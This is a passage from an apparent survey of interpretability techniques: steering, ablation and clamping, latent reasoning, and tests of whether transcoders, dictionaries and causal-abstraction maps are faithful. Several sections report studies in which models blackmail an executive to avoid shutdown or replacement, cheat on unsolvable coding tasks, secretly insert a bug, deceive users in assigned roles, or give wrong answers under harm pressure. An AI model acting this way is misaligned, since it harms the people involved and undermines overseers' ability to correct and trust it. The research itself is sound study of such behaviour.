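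Merging features can also hide their effects. If one feature adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and another in the same group subtracts 3, the group's arrow has a weight of zero. *ADAG* uses the harmonic mean partly to avoid this. With its chosen settings, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10–23% for standard clustering methods.

Patel and colleagues' method also loses the order of the reasoning, because it ignores the layer and position of each feature and the arrows between features. In the binary problem, "20" is first a proposal and later a mistake to explain, and a single group for "20" would cover both. Their labels were also too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic, because the explanation depends on distinguishing "a sum near 92" from "a sum ending in 5".

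When a summary replaces the arrows, the reader can no longer check it. *ADAG* scores its longer descriptions, but another model condenses them into the labels in its diagrams. One group is labelled "urgent medication reminders" but seems to help the model follow instructions in general. A usable map of a long text therefore has to let the reader open any group or sentence and see the features and arrows inside it.

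Another option is to make the written reasoning easier to check. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains models to write their reasoning as a graph, in which each node is a calculation and the arrows show which earlier results that calculation uses. The paper reports that answers depend on these graphs much more than on hidden shortcuts. A reader could check the steps without tracing any features, but would still not know how the model chose those steps.

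### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing any text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes two of them, Coconut and CODI. Coconut uses the last layer's activation directly as the next input, without turning it into a token. CODI does the same but first passes the activation through a small trained network. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to writing ordinary text.

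These vectors can carry far more information than a word. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, has room for more than 12,000 bits at ordinary precision. Researchers have no sentences to resample, and monitors can't read the steps as text. But tracing becomes easier in one respect, because without a random draw between steps, a researcher can calculate slopes from the answer back through the whole sequence of vectors.

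A lens is the obvious tool for reading them. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) points out that the logit lens suits a Coconut model built on GPT-2, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Coconut's creators had applied this lens to puzzles about finding a path through a network of connections. Because it showed several intermediate points at once, they concluded that the model was exploring several paths in parallel. *The Illusion of Superposition?* re-examines this claim, since a vector may resemble several words without the model using each of them.

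*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compared the vectors with the activations of an equivalent model that wrote out its reasoning. It averaged small blocks of vectors to line them up with the written steps, then recovered the activations for those steps with a linear map. The paper concludes that the vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because information can be recoverable from a vector without affecting the answer. Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, so we should expect some resemblance. If a model developed its own vectors through trial and error, there might be no written reasoning to compare them with.

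Testing whether the vectors matter requires changing them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) disturbs either the vectors or the corresponding written tokens and compares the effects. To read the reasoning itself, a researcher would also need to label what each vector contributes, replace one intermediate result with another, and predict the new answer. A verbalizer could suggest the labels, but with no text alongside the vectors, the researcher could check its invented details only against the effects of such edits.

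## Steering and swapping what the model represents

Labels, lens readings and graphs suggest what a part of the network does, and the most direct way to check is to change that part while the model runs. The graph of the Dallas prompt, for example, became convincing only after Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "Texas" with that of "California" and the model answered "Sacramento".

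### Adding, removing and clamping

Steering adds a direction v to an activation h at some strength α, and a negative α pushes the activation away from v:

- h′ = h + αv

Projecting out is a form of ablation. It removes whatever part of h lies along v, where v has length one:

- h′ = h − (h · v)v

Clamping sets a dictionary feature to a fixed value, regardless of its strength on the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp features of a sparse autoencoder. They rebuild the activation from its features, note the error, change one feature's strength from z to α, rebuild the activation again and add the error back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out:

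- h′ = h + (α − z)d

Here d is the feature's direction. Without the error term, the edit would also replace the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and that alone could change the model's behaviour.

All three edits move the activation along a single direction, but by different amounts. Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, "Dallas" is the direction (1, 0), and "Texas" is the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation with 2 units of "Dallas" and 3 of "Texas" is then (3.8, 2.4).

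| Edit | "Texas" added | New activation | "Texas" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (3.8, 2.4) | 3 |
| Steer with α = 2 | 2 | (5.0, 4.0) | 5 |
| Project out | −4.2 | (1.28, −0.96) | −1.2 |
| Clamp to 0 | −3 | (2.0, 0.0) | 0 |
| Clamp to 8 | 5 | (6.8, 6.4) | 8 |

Projecting out removes too much here, because 1.2 of the product h · v = 4.2 comes from "Dallas", which overlaps with "Texas". Clamping to zero gives the right result only if the autoencoder correctly measured the strength of "Texas" as 3. If it had measured 2.5, half a unit of "Texas" would remain.

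The overlap also causes side effects. A later component that detects "Dallas" by comparing activations with (1, 0) reads the first number. Clamping "Texas" to 8 raises that reading from 3.8 to 6.8, although the amount of "Dallas" hasn't changed. Features in a real model should overlap much less than this, but researchers often push a direction far beyond its usual strength at many positions, so small overlaps can matter.

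The swap in lens coordinates described earlier avoids some of this by measuring two overlapping words together before exchanging them.

### Direction, layer, position and strength

A researcher can get a steering direction from a dictionary, a lens, a probe, or the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. A direction that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the direction that rebuilds the activation rather than the one that detects the feature, because a good detector may also have to respond to things other than the concept.

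*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, tests Gemma 3 12B in a scenario where it faces shutdown and can blackmail an executive to prevent it. The model chooses blackmail about two thirds of the time. A direction inside the model reveals this choice, but standard steering methods did not work on that direction. Steering along a nearby direction for "desperate versus calm" could make blackmail more or less frequent.

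Much of a steering vector may also be unnecessary. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests or stop refusing them. They could replace up to 90–99% of a vector's numbers with zeros and keep most of its effect. Vectors from different methods shared some of the same important dimensions.

An edit has to reach the layers that use the information, and a model can use the same concept differently at different depths. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model needed a concept's lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but needed them only in later layers to name it. Ablating the vectors at only one depth would therefore show only part of what the concept does.

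Gurnee and colleagues adapted the injected-thought test described earlier by injecting "lightning" only at the token positions of the user's message. The model named lightning at the point in its reply where it had to say what it had detected, but the injection didn't make it write the word earlier. If they had injected "lightning" throughout the reply, it would have been harder to tell whether the model was reporting the concept or the injection was just pushing it to write the word.

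Researchers usually choose the strength of an edit by trial and error. If the edit is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. Sometimes no strength in between works. When Gurnee and colleagues removed lens vectors from Claude Haiku 4.5 to see how this affected its descriptions of experience, the text lost coherence before the descriptions changed in any other way. Larger models tolerated the removal, but they also tended to become incoherent when the researchers removed more vectors or edited later layers.

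An edit can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering refusal features made a model better at resisting attempts to get round its safeguards. The same edit lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal.

Incoherent text is easy to notice, but a drop in some other ability shows up only in testing. Researchers therefore need to test the edit on unrelated tasks and compare it with a random change of the same size. In the study of descriptions of experience, changes of matched size left the larger models' language close to normal. In a separate test, removing the lens vectors made stories only slightly worse, so a general loss of writing ability doesn't explain the detached tone described earlier.

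When an edit has no effect, the direction may be wrong, but the edit may also be too weak or in the wrong layer, or another part of the network may do the same job.

### Steering compared with asking

Anyone who just wants a model to talk about baseball can ask it to. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares steering with prompting and other simple methods. A language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the chosen concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

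- score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A fluent, relevant reply that barely includes the concept might get 2 for fluency, 2 for relevance and 1 for the concept, for a score of 1.5. If it omits the concept, it scores 0 overall. The measure therefore penalises both edits that are too weak and edits that ruin the text. Prompting did best, and sparse autoencoders did worse than a set of simple baselines.

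Jørgensen and Hansen thought this result understated the performance of sparse autoencoders, because many features may have had poor labels and every feature was steered at the same strength. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and checked how well this predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. They then tried 20 steering strengths for each match, using some replies to choose the strength and others to score it.

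With labels from several of the forums, steering came close to the score *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Prompting did better overall, but steering scored almost as well on including the concept. Skipping the step that filtered features by their effect on the output made little difference, so features that matched a topic also tended to make the model write about it.

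The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score comes from the benchmark's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so the new concepts may be easier. The test used the 50 best matches, so its results may be much better than a typical feature would achieve. The judge was also unreliable, and sometimes gave no points for the concept when the reply was clearly about it.

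Jørgensen and Hansen accept that steering is unlikely to work better than prompting in ordinary use, and they describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model. But prompting can't test a feature's label, because when a model writes about baseball on request, we learn nothing about any particular feature from the reply.

### Predicting which feature will steer

Steering every candidate feature takes time, and the usual descriptions of features don't reliably show which ones will change the model's behaviour. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two transcoder features that are active on the word "green" when a prompt asks for the colour of grass. The features lie in similar layers, are most active on similar passages, and promote similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while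 suppressing the other had no effect.

The two features differed in which later features they feed. Goel, Kauvar and Turner ranked these later features by connection weight, adjusted for how the features are active together on real text. The feature that had no effect mostly feeds features for colour codes in programming, while the other feeds features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green".

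This suggested a prompt on which the apparently useless feature should matter. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answers 00FF00, but with that feature suppressed it answered 0000FF, which is blue. A feature that fails to steer the model's answer to one prompt may therefore be important for another.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, with one feature in each group that changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. They scored each ranking by the position of the correct feature:

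- normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Guessing would rank the correct feature third on average in a group of five. The average rank is about 2.8 with the passages alone and about 2.4 with all three kinds of information. Connections to later features therefore help, but the improvement is modest and comes from only ten groups. A researcher can use these connections to decide which features to steer first, but still has to steer them to find out which one is correct.

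### What a change can prove

Suppose someone adds a strong "Sacramento" direction near the end of the network, and the model answers "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt. This isn't evidence that the model normally uses "Texas" as an intermediate step, because the direction would promote "Sacramento" whether the model reasons in two steps or has memorised the capital.

A more informative test is to change an intermediate step and see whether the right new answer follows. When "California" replaces "Texas", the model has to supply "Sacramento" itself. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a passage whose line length the model gave as 46 characters. They swapped the lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of the corresponding numbers in the sixties, and the answer changed to 65, close to the expected 66. When they asked only for the first letter of the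 number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". That answer contained no number, so the edit is unlikely to have simply promoted the final output.

A swap that works in both directions is also more convincing than a one-way swap. In another test, the prompt said that the model had previously chosen A and that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. When the outcome had made it happy, the lens showed words such as "repeat" and the model chose A again. When the outcome had made it sad, the lens showed words such as "switch" and the model chose B. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" plans reversed both choices, which rules out the possibility that the edit just made one of the letters more likely.

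To show that a step was necessary, a researcher has to remove it and show that the model can no longer produce the answer. Other abilities should survive, and a random edit of the same size should do much less harm. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the small group of attention heads that copy lens vectors between positions. The rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, whereas switching off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. The damage was fairly specific to these reports, since the model's most likely next token on ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

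As with the Spanish passage described earlier, whether the model needs a particular representation depends on the task. When the model only had to continue the passage with the 46-character lines, swapping the numbers didn't change where it broke the line, so it must have used some other representation of line length.

Editing a model's representations supports a claim about its reasoning if changing an intermediate step leads to the correct new answer, or if removing the step specifically prevents the answer. Any other change in the output supports only the claim that the edit can influence the output.

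### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used steering to find out why a model gave wrong answers to questions it could answer (*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct answers).

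With the harmful context present, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, which suggests that the context did not usually change which option the model represented as true. The attention heads that select answers often attended more to the wrong option. If the model had selected the right option and a later layer had reversed the choice, these heads should still have attended mainly to the right one.

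This left the possibility that something was interfering with attention. The researchers split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, using the method described earlier. One feature, labelled "refuse and redirect", is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Together with "harm detection" features on the answer options, it lowered the attention score. In a standard answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

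Steering "refuse and redirect" down restored accuracy to 93%. The result was the same when the researchers changed only the inputs that determine where some middle-layer heads attend, which supports the proposed route. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the gain, because accuracy before steering was already close to the 50% or so expected from random answers to two-option questions.

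If the model had deliberately withheld answers by identifying the right option each time and choosing the other, it would have scored close to zero. Its accuracy of 48.1% fits better with attention that no longer separates the options reliably, although deliberately withholding answers on half of the questions would give the same score.

The role of "harm detection" is less certain. Strengthening it on the wrong option, which should make the heads attend less to that option, raised accuracy to 81%. Weakening it on the right option should also have raised accuracy, but didn't do so consistently. The assessment of harm may be spread across several features and layers, so that suppressing one feature leaves the others active. Consistent with this, the edit that worked had to cover more layers, and earlier ones, than the refusal edit. Some of the interaction also came from error terms that the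 features didn't explain.

Before assistant training, the base model answered all the questions correctly, even with the harmful statements. Later training must have either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. The researchers found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, so the mechanism may also operate in ordinary refusals.

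### Steering with emotion concepts

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes steering with much broader concepts. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories. In one check of the vectors, they gave the model prompts that differed only in how much Tylenol the user reported taking. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

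In test scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "nervous" increased the rate, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

A moderate amount of steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Someone who tested only the large amount and counted cases of blackmail could have missed the effect.

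In coding tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, steering it toward "desperate" increased cheating and steering it toward "calm" reduced it. When the researchers lowered "calm", the cheating often came with outbursts in capital letters. Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

These experiments show that the vectors can change how often the model behaves badly. They are weaker evidence that desperation caused the original 22% blackmail rate, because adding a concept can increase a behaviour that normally has another cause, and "calm" may reduce blackmail through a separate mechanism. The readings make the explanation more plausible, since "desperate" spiked as the unsteered model decided to blackmail and rose after each failed attempt in the coding tasks. If removing "desperate"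 made blackmail less common, that would be better evidence that the model depended on it.

A label as broad as "desperation" can also cover features with different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested several such features in Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail only when they steered with that feature.

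### Training what the model would say if interrupted

Steering lasts only as long as someone applies it. Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change a model's silent reasoning permanently, with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. If models reason using representations of words they might say, training a model to mention honesty when someone interrupts it should make honesty more prominent in its reasoning even when nobody interrupts.

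The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had Haiku 4.5 start each one, and cut the transcript off at a random turn. They added a question asking the model to pause and reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. To produce the answer, they showed Haiku 4.5 twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and told it to apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They removed the principles from the finished examples and trained the model only on the reflections, not on continuing the task.

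They evaluated the model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In the first, it continued 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly inserted one. The model then had to summarise its progress. In the second, it played 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as exaggerating legal risks to win more business. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more dishonest ones.

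After the training, the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often before the model replied. To test whether these words mattered, the researchers removed the lens vectors for the ethics and reflection words that had increased most, 176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second.

| Benchmark and condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
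| Invented bug, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deceptive role, vectors removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the invented bugs, removing these representations reversed most of the trained model's improvement, shrinking the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. Because the same removal left the untrained model's score unchanged, this is good evidence that the trained model's greater honesty depended on the representations.

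For deceptive roles, removing the vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10, so part of the effect doesn't come from the training. The gap between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on these roles must depend on concepts outside the list of 63 words, or on changes that the lens didn't detect.

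## Checking whether the map is true

A successful edit is good evidence for a label, but the map can still be wrong. Some faults are easy to see, such as error nodes in a graph or an invented quotation in a verbal description. Others don't show in the map, and finding them requires a test designed to detect them.

### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder may match an MLP's outputs while computing them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this with sorting, where different algorithms put a list in the same order. The transcoder's computation can differ from the MLP's even when every feature has a clear meaning.

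Olah demonstrated this on a network whose mechanism he knew exactly. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

- y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each output depends only on the input in the same place. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), turn up repeatedly in the training data. At a rate of 5%, the transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on p and produced p:

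- contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The original network has no such feature and processes p like any other input. The transcoder learned the feature because the sparsity penalty in this experiment was close to a count of active features, and this one special feature replaces the three ordinary ones otherwise needed to reproduce p.

The difference appears only when p is slightly altered. Suppose that λ is 1, b is 2, and the special feature handles p alone. If the first number in p falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network returns (0.9, 1, 1). The special feature computes 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), so all three outputs fall although only one input changed.

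Olah's proposed remedy is to make the transcoder match the MLP's slopes as well as its outputs. If J is the table of slopes, the extra penalty is:

- penalty = average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² over random vectors v

This method compares how the transcoder and the original layer respond to random nudges, which takes much less computation than the full tables. It removed the memorised feature but left some of the ordinary ones slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and he expects superposition to blur the slopes of real networks, so a perfect match may not be the right goal. A researcher can still test an existing transcoder this way, by nudging the input it shares with the original layer and checking whether their outputs change in the same way.

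Cross-layer transcoders can depart more freely from the original model's computation because a feature in an early layer can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model that computes Boolean functions in known steps. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid its intermediate results.

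The Dallas graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder, which tends to flatten chains, so the step through "Texas" is unlikely to be an artifact of the method. The direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful. It could be a chain that the transcoder has flattened, but we can't tell from the graph alone.

### Dictionaries that disagree

A dictionary starts training from random numbers, and those numbers affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their starting values. For one MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same problem in three language models, at several layers and on two datasets.

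The older kind of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of feature strengths, was more stable than TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features. This was true even when Paulo and Belrose controlled for how many features were active.

A feature that turns up in only one run isn't necessarily false. One dictionary might divide Texas into features for law and geography, while another divides it into cities and history, and both could rebuild the same activations. Suppressing all the Texas features together might have the same effect with either dictionary. But the first dictionary wouldn't prove that the model has a separate part for Texan law. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

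To check a map for this problem, a researcher can train a second dictionary from a different starting point and look for the closest counterpart of each important feature. If a feature has no close counterpart, a group of features in the second dictionary may still do the same job. This check is needed even when reconstruction is good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

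Two dictionaries of the same design may share the same biases, so switching to another kind of unit is a harder test. In the Dallas case, Arora and colleagues found similar groups using neurons in Llama, without a dictionary.

### Convincing labels for random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual automatic scores for features don't reliably distinguish a trained network from one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

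A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and random layers mix these vectors without erasing them. A dictionary can therefore find a direction that is active whenever "Texas" appears in the text. The label "mentions of Texas" would have good precision and recall, but it would describe the input rather than anything the network does with it.

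A high score for a set of labels therefore means little without a control. To check whether the labels depend on what the model learned, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same text and labelling model. If the labels predict activity 80% of the time in the trained network and 75% of the time in the random one, training accounts for at most five of those 80 points. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers another control, which compares a trained autoencoder with random baselines. Using a random dictionary as the baseline shows whether the labels depend on what the autoencoder learned.

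Some features are also much harder to explain away than others. The "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt are active even though the prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", and a random network couldn't connect Dallas to Texas. Such features are better evidence than a high average score over thousands of features, most of which may respond only to particular words.

### Several explanations for one network

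Researchers can also start without a dictionary by writing down a short algorithm, such as "find the state, then name its capital", and searching the network for activations that correspond to each step. This approach is part of a framework called causal abstraction. To test a proposed match, they patch the relevant part of the activation from one prompt into the network's run on another, then check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same exchange. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these exchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree.

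Even when an algorithm scores perfectly, others may fit too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, one checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, while another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". They give the same answers but have different intermediate steps.

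Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in several places in the same network. Starting from the network instead, they looked for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They found many, and each allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons.

These results come from tiny networks and Boolean functions. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation only has to be right in four cases. A language model has vastly more inputs, each of which could rule out some explanations, but it also has vastly more places where an explanation could be found. The experiments show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they didn't measure how many rival explanations a typical circuit in a language model has.

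Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict the network's behaviour or allow someone to control it, and several explanations can do that. This is reasonable as long as those explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. For an auditor, those cases include situations nobody has tested, where two explanations with equal scores may make different predictions.

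A researcher can have the right algorithm and still be unsure where the network carries out each step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can respond the same way to corresponding interventions without this establishing where the network represents each variable. A researcher who has found "the state" in one group of directions should therefore check whether other groups would have passed the same test.

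### When the search does the work

An intermediate step may not correspond to a single neuron or direction, so researchers often learn a new set of coordinates for the activations. A reversible function φ, the alignment map, converts each activation into these coordinates. The researcher exchanges some of them between two runs and converts the result back:

- h_new = φ⁻¹(coordinates of the original activation, with the chosen ones taken from the other run)

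Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's answer after the exchange matches the algorithm's. The method usually allows φ only to rotate the activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, the test can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The proof has five premises:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
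- No two inputs lead to the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third premises best explain why. If an activation identifies its input exactly, a sufficiently complicated φ can in effect recover both prompts, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. In that case, φ is solving the task itself. The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples could find it.

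The experiments show that training can often find such a map. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, they matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The proof doesn't cover these cases, because its last premise is false for them.

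In the same experiments, the non-linear map performed poorly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests that it had learned about particular names. An explanation of how the model uses word order should work for any names. Exchanges on held-out material are therefore much better evidence for a map than exchanges on more examples of the same kind.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy followed the 410-million-parameter model's own ability during training and came close to perfect only at the end, although it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. This would be a good reason to insist on linear maps if models store their intermediate results linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that there was no known case of a pretrained language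 model representing a causal variable non-linearly, though some linear features need more than one dimension. This is weak evidence for linear storage, since most searches have looked for linear representations.

### Swaps that connect unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes exchanges that work by joining a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that changes the output, although the model itself doesn't connect the two.

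The main example is deliberately absurd. In English, the gender of a subject doesn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural, so no part of a competent model should use gender to choose "are" after "the woman". Suppose an activation has one coordinate for gender and another for grammatical number, and the model uses only grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are". Now suppose someone swaps the component along the diagonal between the two, in the direction (1, 1)/√2.

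| Activation | Gender | Grammatical number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | is |
| "The man" with the diagonal component of "the woman" | 0 | 1 | are |

The two subjects differ by 4 in gender, so the exchange adds 2 to both values, which is enough to make the verb plural. The diagonal connects gender to the verb, which makes it look as if the model has a feature that does this. If the model represented gender half as strongly, at −1 and 1, the exchange would add only 1, which is halfway from singular to plural. A map that can stretch directions as well as rotate them could compensate for the weaker representation.

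Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the groups of activations are far enough apart relative to their spread. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found such a map for gender and verbs in Pythia 1B by adding a stretch of just two coordinates to the usual rotation.

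The danger is greater when the proposed step is plausible. A model that adds 27 and 64 might represent that 7 + 4 requires carrying a 1. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but researchers who used rotations to look for such a variable in it had not found one. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could replace the supposed variable with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, and change the answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

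The researchers then checked the result by moving activations to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space. Sums with and without carrying differed along one diagonal, but moving activations along it didn't change the answer. Moving them along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10 in either direction. The researchers could also use the carrying signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which shouldn't be possible if the variable represents only carrying. When they repeated the check on subject-verb agreement, moving activations along the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb.

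Removing the two dimensions reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so a model that could no longer carry should fail on nearly half of the sums. The small drop is strong evidence against the supposed variable, though not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one.

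These illusions are a broader version of one that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2023. In their version, one direction separates the inputs but has no effect on later layers. Another can change the output but is normally dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary between the inputs. Patching along a line between the two activates the dormant direction. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't false just because it uses a direction with no later effect. A real feature may be only partly aligned with the directions the next layer uses, so part of it will have no effect there. If "Texas" were the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the next layer used only the second number, the first would have no effect, but "Texas" would still be a real feature.

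*Parasite Features* avoids this dispute by asking whether the model connects the two directions in normal operation. It also notes that the edited activation may resemble ones the model produces naturally for other inputs. Checking that an edited activation looks normal will therefore miss some parasites.

The risk is highest when training chooses a direction to make a swap succeed. The Dallas experiment is less at risk because its transcoder was trained to reproduce MLP outputs, not to produce "Texas" and "California" features that could be swapped. It could still be affected, since Sutter and colleagues speculate that a dictionary could also merge a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated one that changes outputs.

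### Interference weights

The maps so far explain particular prompts or tasks. A map of the whole model would list how strongly every feature affects every other one. A researcher can calculate these connections from the weights alone, as described earlier.

Superposition makes many of these connections misleading. In a space of 256 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 1/16 in size. Thousands of features that share such a space will therefore have non-zero connections to one another, even if those connections serve no purpose. Interference weights are the ones among these that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse.

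*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives specific examples from a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. In capitalised titles, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

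The direct path from the current token, the attention path and the MLP path each give their highest score to a different wrong continuation. The model still correctly predicts "E" because these errors differ and all three paths score "E" fairly high. Someone who read only the strongest connection in each path would misunderstand how the model completes the word.

The size of a connection is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner, Wu and Batson measure two other properties. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much worse the predictions become on average when someone removes it. For a connection of weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability q, they estimate:

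- effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² q(1 − q)

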